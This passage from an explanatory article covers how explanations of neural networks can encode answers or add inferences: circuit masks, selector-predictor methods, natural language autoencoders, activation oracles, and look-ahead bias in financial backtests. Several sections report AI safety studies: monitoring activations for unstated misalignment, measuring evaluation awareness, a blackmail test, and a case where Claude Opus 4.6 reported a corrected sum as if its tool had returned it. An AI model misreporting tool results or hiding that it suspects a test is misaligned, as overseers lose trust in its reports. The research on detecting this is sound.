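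The researchers also varied the data they used to find a circuit with ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections as long as the model's output changes little.

| Data used to find the circuit | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Errors given half the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

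So including more errors changes the circuit's behaviour considerably and somewhat reduces its match on correct answers. The ordinary mix already contained some errors, so this isn't a clean comparison of circuits found with and without them. It also compares only the circuits' answers, not their components.

More errors in the data don't always close the gap between the shares of correct answers and errors that a circuit reproduces. For Gemma 2 2B on difficult science questions, errors made up 38% of the data, but a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. Errors also tend to be close decisions, which a small inaccuracy can reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, this removed the gap for a circuit with 2% of the connections, which reproduced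 46.7% of the close correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. For the hand-made GPT-2 circuit, the gap barely changed.

The researchers searched for heads missing from that circuit that would help it reproduce errors, and added 63 head outputs at particular token positions. Because they had chosen these by looking at the answers, they tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors.

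Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced this information with that from a prompt that said "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to", the circuit again gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object should not affect who receives it, so someone studying only successes would have little reason to look for these heads.

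### Ninety-six percent accuracy from one pixel

Masks that mark inputs as important can also depend on the answer. Some methods train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and chooses a few parts to keep, and a predictor has to identify the class from those parts. If the predictor succeeds, the chosen parts seem to contain the evidence.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let it keep a single pixel per image. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel's brightness can't reveal that much, but the selector can classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one place for a 3 and another for a 7. With 784 pixels to choose from, a position can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes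 only about 3.3.

Training rewards this. The researchers proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, a method that penalises larger masks does best by selecting at most one feature.

Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. Random masks carry no information about the class, so this predictor has to rely on the visible values. Given L2X's single pixels, it was 11.4% accurate, roughly chance. The researchers also proposed REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks and then trains a selector to work with it. REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X.

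A selector can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is informative if a blood test for heart damage (troponin) is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the test is normal. The selector's choice of image then reveals the blood result, even though the explanation leaves it out. In synthetic datasets where one input similarly determined which others mattered, L2X selected that input in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and REAL-X always selected it.

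### Leaving out the evidence against

Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME score each input by its effect on a particular class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that the highest-scoring inputs can make this class seem too likely, because they leave out evidence against it. In the paper's example, a hospital note suggests a 55% chance that a patient will be readmitted, but without the word "denies" in "denies chest pain", the chance appears to be 80%. In log-odds, the full note might combine +1.39 for the pain and −1.19 for the denial to give +0.20, or 55%, while the explanation shows only the +1.39.

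When a method selects inputs to explain the true class, the selected inputs can predict the label better than the whole input does, which shows that the label has leaked into the selection. When the method explains the class the model predicted, this can't happen on average, because the prediction is computed from the input. But in individual cases, the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it was.

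The researchers tested seven such methods on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital notes. When the methods explained the true class, many of them did better with a few selected inputs than with all of them. Some of this could be error in the evaluating model, but methods that don't depend on a class showed a smaller excess. These alternatives look for a subset $S$ of the inputs that preserves the whole distribution over classes, which means making

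$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

small. In a comparison where the other methods explained the predicted class, such a method scored best on two of the three datasets, while LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on hospital notes. Explaining one class is still reasonable if the question is about that class throughout, such as which parts of a molecule help to stop bacteria growing.

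### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. Let $x_v$ be the input values at a set of positions $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

Knowing that the method chose these inputs helps to predict the label $y$, even for someone who already knows the inputs' values.

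One of their examples uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with 90% probability if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with 90% probability if $c = 0$. An explanation that shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ is relevant lets a reader predict the label with 90% accuracy. The value of $a$ alone gives only 70%, because half the time the label depends on $b$. The other 20 percentage points come from the choice of which coin to show, which reveals the hidden coin $c$.

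Two older tests, ROAR and FRESH, check whether the remaining inputs still predict the label. They give this explanation a perfect score, since nothing useful remains once the relevant coin is gone. EVAL-X, measured by average log-likelihood, does better. Puli and colleagues proved that the best possible explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but an encoding explanation can still beat an honest one that is less informative. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

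$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v)\big]$$

With $\alpha = 20$, the value they used, the formulas give these scores for the coins (higher is better):

| Explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant coin and $c$ | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant coin only (encodes) | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |

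REAL-X, the remedy proposed in 2021, can fail in the same way. When the researchers limited it to keeping one input, it hid the switch in at least 80% of examples in a simulation and in every image in a test with cats and dogs.

Language models also do this when they select words as an explanation. In one experiment, Llama 3 read reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. It was told to select every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

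### Replies and repairs

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that EVAL-X can be gamed. They took a model's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that prediction, without looking at how the model had reached it. With 100 words highlighted, accuracy under EVAL-X was 92.4%, almost the same as the model's own 92.5%. A good EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. This doesn't contradict the later proof, which concerns the best possible log-likelihood, not accuracy.

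Another fix is to change the values that replace hidden inputs. If a method always uses zero, the predictor can learn what the zeros mean. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) instead uses random values drawn from the data, which makes hidden inputs hard to recognise. In theory, the replacements should also fit the inputs that remain visible, but the method draws each one independently because that is much easier. The paper reports no leakage in its experiments.

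Selection can create misleading patterns even if the original data contain none. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy in training, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised much of its training data. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) found that masks from saliency methods, which have no trained selector, can also carry information in irrelevant inputs. This happened especially in tasks built on XOR, and several methods rarely did it on simpler data.

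### From input masks to circuits

A circuit is also a mask, but over a network's components. If the circuit is the same for every prompt, like the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the choice of components can't reveal the answer to a particular prompt, so it never encodes under the definition above. The choice can still reflect the prompts that researchers used to find the circuit.

Attribution graphs and VPD's importance values change from prompt to prompt, so they could encode the answer. The risk of an arbitrary code is lower, however, because no new predictor is trained to decode the mask. The rest of the network is frozen, and it was never trained to output "Mary" when one head is kept and "John" when another is kept.

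Masking components that oppose an answer can make the frozen network favor that answer more strongly, just as deleting "denies" can make a hospital note more alarming. VPD's six subcomponents for "her" made the word more likely than the full model did. Fixed circuits can be one-sided too. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, ACDC's circuit favored the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 did, scoring 1.17, and a circuit from another automatic method scored 1.49, although both methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its errors. The replacement activations also affect the score. The second method scored 1.00 when they came from other prompts instead of averages.

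The frozen attention pattern in the "Aunt Sally" graph hid why the model attended to that name, just as the selector chose an image without showing the blood test.

The proposed tests are harder to apply to a network's components. EVAL-X and STRIPE-X give high scores to explanations that select inputs whose values predict the label. This makes sense for pixels because they all exist before the network computes anything, but components get their values during the computation. The last layer's output predicts the answer almost perfectly, so an explanation that always selected it would score very well without encoding anything, yet it would not show how the network arrived at the answer.

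## Written explanations that use later text or add their own inferences

Interpretability research produces many short descriptions of features, such as "this feature responds to requests for legal advice". Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists 131,072 features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Because that is far too many to label by hand, language models write many of the descriptions. The language model may use text that came after the activation, or may add an inference that the network had not made.

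### Labels written from example passages

Researchers can label a feature automatically by collecting passages where it is most active and asking a language model what the passages have in common. One Llama feature on Neuronpedia is labeled "priorities". The site credits the label to Gemini 2.0 Flash and a method called "np_max-act", apparently named after the maximum activations it uses. The reliability of such a label depends partly on where each passage ended.

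In a text-generating model, a feature's strength $f_t$ at token $t$ depends only on the text up to that token, $x_{\le t}$. For someone who knows that text, the feature and the continuation $x_{>t}$ have nothing more to reveal about each other:

$$p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}, f_t) = p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})$$

If a passage runs past the active token, the labelling model reads words that can't have affected the feature's activation on that token. Suppose a feature is active on "Dear" at the start of letters, and a name follows in 18 of 20 passages. A model that reads the full passages might write "greetings addressed to a named person". But if names follow "Dear" just as often in letters where the feature is inactive, the label describes letters in general rather than this feature.

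Later text can also be useful. If an excerpt begins only a few words before the active token, the network may have processed pages of a contract that are missing from the labelling model's input, and a clause after the token may be the only sign of them. The labelling model can then use that clause to infer something the feature could depend on, as the second reading did for the ship's position. Later text may also hint at what the feature does, such as helping to produce a name, but only an intervention can confirm that effect.

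Researchers can measure the effect of later text by having the same model write two labels for each feature, one from full passages and one from passages cut off at the active token. A second model then uses each label to predict where the feature is active in new text, reading only up to the token it is judging. Scoring the labels on full passages would hide a label's reliance on later text, because the second model could look for the same later clues.

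### Turning an activation into text and back

Newer tools describe a single activation in a few short paragraphs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety work that can be useful soon, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

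Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool for describing activations in words, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training minimises

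$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

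This loss doesn't require explanations to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "Paris" for every Dallas activation and "Dallas" for every Paris activation, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the error would be the same as with the correct names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 so that the explanations would start out readable, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point.

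Claude wrote each summary from only the text up to the token in question, but it was prompted to describe what a language model would use there to predict the next tokens. For a text that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary completed the name as "Joseon Dynasty" and predicted that quoted dialogue would follow. The verbaliser therefore starts out imitating another model's predictions, whether or not the activation contains them.

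### Why reconstruction doesn't penalise extra inferences

The verbaliser has as many layers as the original model. In the Claude NLAs, an activation taken from two thirds of the way up the original model enters the verbaliser at the bottom and passes through every layer. Given an activation that represents only Dallas, the verbaliser might infer Texas and Austin itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could in principle "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes".

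A formula from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, helps to show why training would allow this. When activations and reconstructions all have length 1, the smallest expected error for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that lead to this explanation. If the verbaliser always writes "Dallas, so the answer is Austin" where it could have written "Dallas", the same activations lead to either version, so the average and the smallest possible error are the same. The only disadvantage of the extra inference is that it uses up some of the available length.

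Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass the test. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found early evidence of this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

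### Wrong details that still help

Many claims in NLA explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA explanation included a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

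Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text up to the activation contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. Another language model that read only the explanation still picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three models, and false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate for Claude models, but the two groups used different models and judges.

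These percentages don't directly measure how often the explanations are wrong about the network. If a model has planned the word "rabbit" but not yet written it, a correct report of the plan would probably count as unsupported, because the word isn't in the text so far. A claim can also be true of the text even if the activation contained no information about it.

The reconstructor offers a limited check on single claims. Researchers delete a claim $c$ and measure how much the error grows:

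$$\Delta_c = \lVert h - R(z_{-c}) \rVert^2 - \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z_{-c}$ is the explanation without the claim. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to rely on them for individual claims. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. That makes sense, because the name of the wrong king can still reveal the right dynasty. The check also can't distinguish an added inference from a true but redundant claim, since deleting either may change nothing.

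A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together could also develop a private code, like the selector that encoded a digit in the position of one pixel. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore scores explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

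### Training on false summaries

In 2026, other researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to test how much an NLA depends on the summaries it starts from. They first gave every summary an extra sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to identify an activation.

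False statements about the text were much harder to remove. The researchers had Claude make every statement in the summaries false, and an NLA that started from these summaries still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. But a judge rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as plausible. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

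One reason may be that the false summaries usually still quoted the final word correctly. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A good score can therefore depend on a small part of the explanation and provide little evidence for the other claims in it. The study used one fairly small model, and the judge rated claims about the text, not about the model's computation.

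Lek and colleagues tried changing the reward instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but it earns no extra reward under the original reward because those two directions average to zero, just as all four do. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, and knowing that the direction is left or right helps with that task. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false and unsupported claims. They acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording.

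### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Editing an explanation can provide causal evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction, which they added to the model's activation at the line break only:

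$$\Delta = R(z_{edit}) - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. But it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The weaker result for Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

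A strong push towards "mouse" might produce that word even if the original activation had contained no plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a second test, in which the user asked for an odd number but, according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token made odd answers more common, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't put the desired answer into the explanation, so simply promoting a word can't explain the result. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

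Both tests support only the content that the researchers edited, not the rest of the explanation. In the poetry experiment, the NLA's explanations also quoted an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt.

### The verbaliser's own knowledge

An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about activations, such as whether a film review is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. In one training task, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. Like a probe for future tokens, the oracle can learn to forecast text that the original model had not yet selected.

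*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also recover the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. The answer would then depend on the oracle's own knowledge and could be correct even if the original model never computed it.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to answer from the original model's activations, and averaged its results over layers 1 to 15. For comparison, they gave the original model the input text without activations. They also trained a separate model to recover the input text from activations and gave its output to the original model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

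| Question | From activations | From the original text | From the recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The average was 64% whether the answers came from activations or from the original text. So success on these questions doesn't show that the activations contained the answers. An early activation might represent only the country, and the verbaliser could supply the currency from memory, just as it could turn Dallas into Austin. The somewhat better results for athletes could reflect information from the original model, but training could also have made the verbaliser better at answering such questions.

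In a further experiment, the verbaliser made up answers from its own knowledge when it knew facts that the original model did not. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalisers may describe a model's added knowledge reliably only when both models know similar things.

One result from Karvonen and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They used 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without stating it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Always guessing the same word would score about 5%, so the activations must have provided some of the information.

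In an auditing test of NLAs, it was harder to tell whether information came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about supposed biases in reward models from made-up documents, including a fictional Oxford study. The NLA sometimes named the study even on general prompts. But its verbaliser had started as a copy of that same model, so the name could have come from the verbaliser's weights. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the content of the activation mattered too. Either source can help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but only information from the activation is evidence of what a particular layer represented.

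*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the explanation process into two steps to make added inferences easier to see. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate frozen model answers questions about the reconstruction. A researcher can read the reconstruction to check whether it contains the answer or the second model added it. The method improved the recovery of a text's main points by up to 17.1 percentage points and of its details by up to 9.3. However, because it aims to recover the input, it is poorly suited to finding conclusions that the original model drew from that input.

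### Asking the model afterwards

Asking a model is a simpler way to find out what it believed. After a safety test, for example, a researcher might ask whether the preceding conversation was an evaluation. But the model answers from a later position, with access to the whole conversation, including its own earlier response. The question may also suggest an idea the model had not considered.

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a conversation is a test, and each of three clues triples the odds. If it had used only one clue when it acted, its odds were 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. When someone asks later, it may combine all three clues and reach 27 to 9, or 75%. The 75% figure may be a better estimate of whether the conversation was a test, but it misstates the belief behind the action.

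Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to a follow-up question. The first, which they present as speculation, is that the verbaliser should be less able to draw new conclusions because it receives one activation instead of the full conversation. The second is that a follow-up question relies on the model to answer honestly, whereas an NLA might reveal a belief that the model would deny.

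The argument is strongest when the clues are at different positions and attention has not yet brought them together, because no reader of a single activation can combine them. It is weaker when one activation already contains all the clues, because a verbaliser with a full stack of layers could combine them itself, as a nonlinear reader could in the grammar example, and report an inference that the model had not yet made.

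This could explain some measurements of "evaluation awareness". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response as aware if the explanation of any token showed awareness of being tested. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested in writing. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce this percentage. But a verbaliser that recognised the style of a test could produce the same pattern, because the texts differed.

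Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative. They ran the same evaluations while adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations or subtracting it. The NLA's measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, so the verbaliser does respond to this content when it is present. They claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief, not that the two are numerically equal.

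A researcher can keep later text out of a model's explanation by cutting off the conversation at the moment of interest and asking for the explanation there. However, the model can still combine earlier clues for the first time when it answers.

Comparing an NLA's explanations of successive tokens can help to show more closely when a thought arose. In one case, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 an incorrect answer of 492 to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had returned it. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on the NLA not having missed an earlier plan, and NLA explanations do sometimes omit a model's thoughts. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail,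 the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

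## How finance keeps future information out of historical tests

A backtest applies a trading rule or forecasting model to past data to see how well it would have worked. Suppose a rule buys shares at the end of June in any company whose profits rose between April and June. The rule might do well on historical data, but companies publish those profits in July or August, so nobody could have followed it. Look-ahead bias is the error that results when a backtest uses information that was not available at the time.

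Later information can enter a backtest through the inputs, the fitted parameters or the selection of data, the same three ways it enters an explanation of a network.

### Inputs, parameters and selection

Reporting delays are the simplest problem with inputs. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested many published predictors of the US stock market. They waited a month before using each inflation figure, because it is published the following month. Companies also correct accounts after publishing them, and a database that keeps only the corrected version puts later knowledge into earlier dates. A centred average does the same by averaging each month's value with those of the months on both sides. It is an acausal filter, like the ones that distorted the brain recordings.

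Future information is harder to detect in fitted parameters. A rule that buys shares when prices are "unusually low" needs an estimate of the usual level. If that estimate is calculated from the whole test period, the rule's decisions depend on later prices, even if the only price it takes as input is the current one.

Selection bias can arise when a backtest includes only companies that still exist today. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 95 gain 10% and 5 go bankrupt, leaving their shares worthless. An investor who put equal amounts into all 100 would have earned 4.5%, but a backtest on the survivors gives 10%. Researchers can also select the predictor with hindsight, by testing a formula on decades when nobody yet knew it would work. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, re-examined 29 newer predictors and 17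 older ones with data up to 2020, and found that most had already lost their empirical support. This may be because the predictors were chosen with hindsight, but the economy may also have changed.

### Consumption, wealth and the calendar

A well-known dispute about fitted parameters concerns a predictor called cay. Lettau and Ludvigson (2001), in *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth, and Expected Stock Returns*, reported that US stock returns tend to be high after periods in which households spend a lot relative to their wealth and income. Their measure is

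$$cay_t = c_t - \beta_a a_t - \beta_y y_t$$

where $c$, $a$ and $y$ are the logarithms of consumption, asset wealth and labour income. According to their theory, the three are cointegrated: each can drift without limit, but this combination keeps returning to its average. Households that expect good returns can afford to spend more today, so a high value should come before high returns.

The measure did unusually well for a forecast only one quarter ahead. Kalotay, Gray and Sin (2005) found in *Consumer Expectations and Short Horizon Return Predictability* that the measure explained 9.39% of the variance in the next quarter's excess returns (returns above the interest on Treasury bills) in data from 1951 to 2003. The dividend yield, a more traditional predictor, explained 1.86%.

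But Lettau and Ludvigson had estimated the weights $\beta_a$ and $\beta_y$ from the whole period, so data from the 1990s helped determine the value of cay in 1960. The later data entered through the parameters, as in the Kuttner model of the output gap.

Brennan and Xia (2005), in *tay's as good as cay*, tested how much this mattered by replacing consumption with the date:

$$tay_t = t - \beta_a a_t - \beta_y y_t$$

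The date contains no information about what households expect, yet tay predicted returns as well as cay or better. When Brennan and Xia re-estimated the weights each period using only the data available at the time, neither measure could forecast returns outside the data used to fit it. They concluded that cay's apparent success came mainly from look-ahead bias.

A coin-tossing example shows how a fitted average can create a prediction. A price starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on each of two fair tosses, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Nothing known after the first toss can predict the second. But suppose a researcher measures how far the price after the first toss was above its average over the whole period:

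$$s_1 - \frac{0 + s_1 + (s_1 + s_2)}{3} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{3}$$

This measure contains the second toss with a minus sign, so a low value seems to predict a rise, and the measure appears to explain 50% of the variance in the next move. If the researcher uses the average up to the first toss instead, the measure is $s_1/2$ and explains none of that variance. The effect is weaker in longer series, where a single move makes up less of the deviation.

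### What the authors of cay replied

According to Kalotay and colleagues, Lettau and Ludvigson responded in 2002 that the weights are fixed shares of wealth, which households know if the theory is right. An economist who uses the whole sample is then only measuring these shares more accurately. Lettau and Ludvigson also argued from cointegration that if cay always returns to its average, a high value must be followed by lower consumption, higher income or higher wealth. Cay did not seem to predict consumption, income or wealth outside the stock market, so it had to predict stock market wealth.

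A blog post, *lettau ludvigson vs time trend* (2008), summarises Lettau and Ludvigson's published reply to Brennan and Xia. They argued that estimating the weights on the full sample does not by itself make the forecasting power spurious, that tay probably has more economic content than its inventors realised, and that in-sample tests are more credible than out-of-sample tests. The blogger was unconvinced, arguing that an economic variable should do better than a time trend.

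If consumption, wealth and income have a stable long-run relationship, later data improve the estimate of something that was already true, as the second reading did for the ship's position. The coin-toss price, by contrast, had no normal level to return to, and the researcher created one by averaging over the whole period. The argument from cointegration cannot settle whether the relationship exists, because it assumes that it does.

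Welch and Goyal accept that tests within the sample are better at detecting a real effect if the model is correct and stable. They recommend tests outside the sample to check whether the model is stable. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh later described a related difficulty with other predictors in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*. They adjusted financial ratios for shifts in their long-run levels and found a stable relationship with returns within the sample. The relationship was hard to exploit in real time, mainly because the size of each shift was uncertain.

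Which data to use also depends on the question. Guo (2003), in *On the Real-Time Forecasting Ability of the Consumption-Wealth Ratio*, reports Lettau and Ludvigson's view that economists should use the full sample to study whether expected returns vary over time. An investor deciding what to buy, however, can use only what is known that day. Guo also cites evidence that favours cay over the calendar-based tay, which lost its predictive power beside cay once the regression included recent market volatility and a measure of short-term interest rates.

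### When the statistics themselves change

Re-estimating the weights still leaves some hindsight, because statistical agencies later revise their figures. Guo (2008), in *Data Revisions and Out-of-Sample Stock Return Predictability*, separated the two problems. He re-estimated cay every quarter using only earlier quarters, once with the figures published at the time and once with those figures as they stood in 2002. The table shows the typical forecast error (root mean square) for quarterly returns from 1996 to 2002.

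| Forecast based on | Figures published at the time | 2002 figures |
|---|---|---|
| cay alone | 0.1145 | 0.1063 |
| cay, market volatility and interest rates | 0.1123 | 0.1014 |

Simply predicting a constant return gave an error of 0.1042, so only the combined forecast with 2002 figures was better.

Guo also tested a strategy that held shares when this kind of combined forecast was above the return on safe assets and held bonds otherwise. With the 2002 figures, $100 invested in 1968 grew to $7,621 by the end of 2002. With the figures investors had at the time, it grew to $2,567, about the same as the $2,483 from holding shares throughout.

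One revision explains much of the difference in the late 1990s. In 1999, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reclassified employers' contributions to government workers' pension plans. This lowered measured labour income for 1996 and 1997 and raised cay. An investor using the original figures would have seen a very low cay, moved into bonds and missed a large rise in share prices.

Guo doesn't see this as evidence against the theory. If cay measures something real, it should predict best when the data are most accurate. An investor could also, in principle, have classified the pension contributions correctly from the start. But no one who relied on the official figures could have obtained the $7,621.

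### Point-in-time data and walk-forward tests

A point-in-time database solves the problem of revised inputs by keeping every version of every figure with its publication date. In Guo's notation, $C_{t,v}$ is consumption in quarter $t$ as published in quarter $v$. A backtest of a decision in quarter $s$ may use only figures with $v \le s$. The database should also contain the companies that later failed, so that the backtest covers all the shares an investor could have bought at the time.

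Walk-forward testing keeps future data out of fitted parameters. At each date, the researcher fits the model to the data available by then, makes the next forecast and moves forward one step. Welch and Goyal built a version of cay this way, re-estimating its weights every period. But the early forecasts rely on very little data. Guo found that cay's estimated weights fluctuated widely before about 1991, so a predictor can fail a walk-forward test partly because its early estimates are poor.

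Walk-forward testing also can't remove hindsight from the researcher's choices. A researcher who tests 100 rules this way and reports the best one has still used the outcomes to choose it.

### Purging and embargo

Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. Researchers hold out one block of months for testing, train the model on the others, and repeat with a different block each time. But the training months can then share information with the test months. Marcos López de Prado's book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) recommends two safeguards against this, purging and an embargo.

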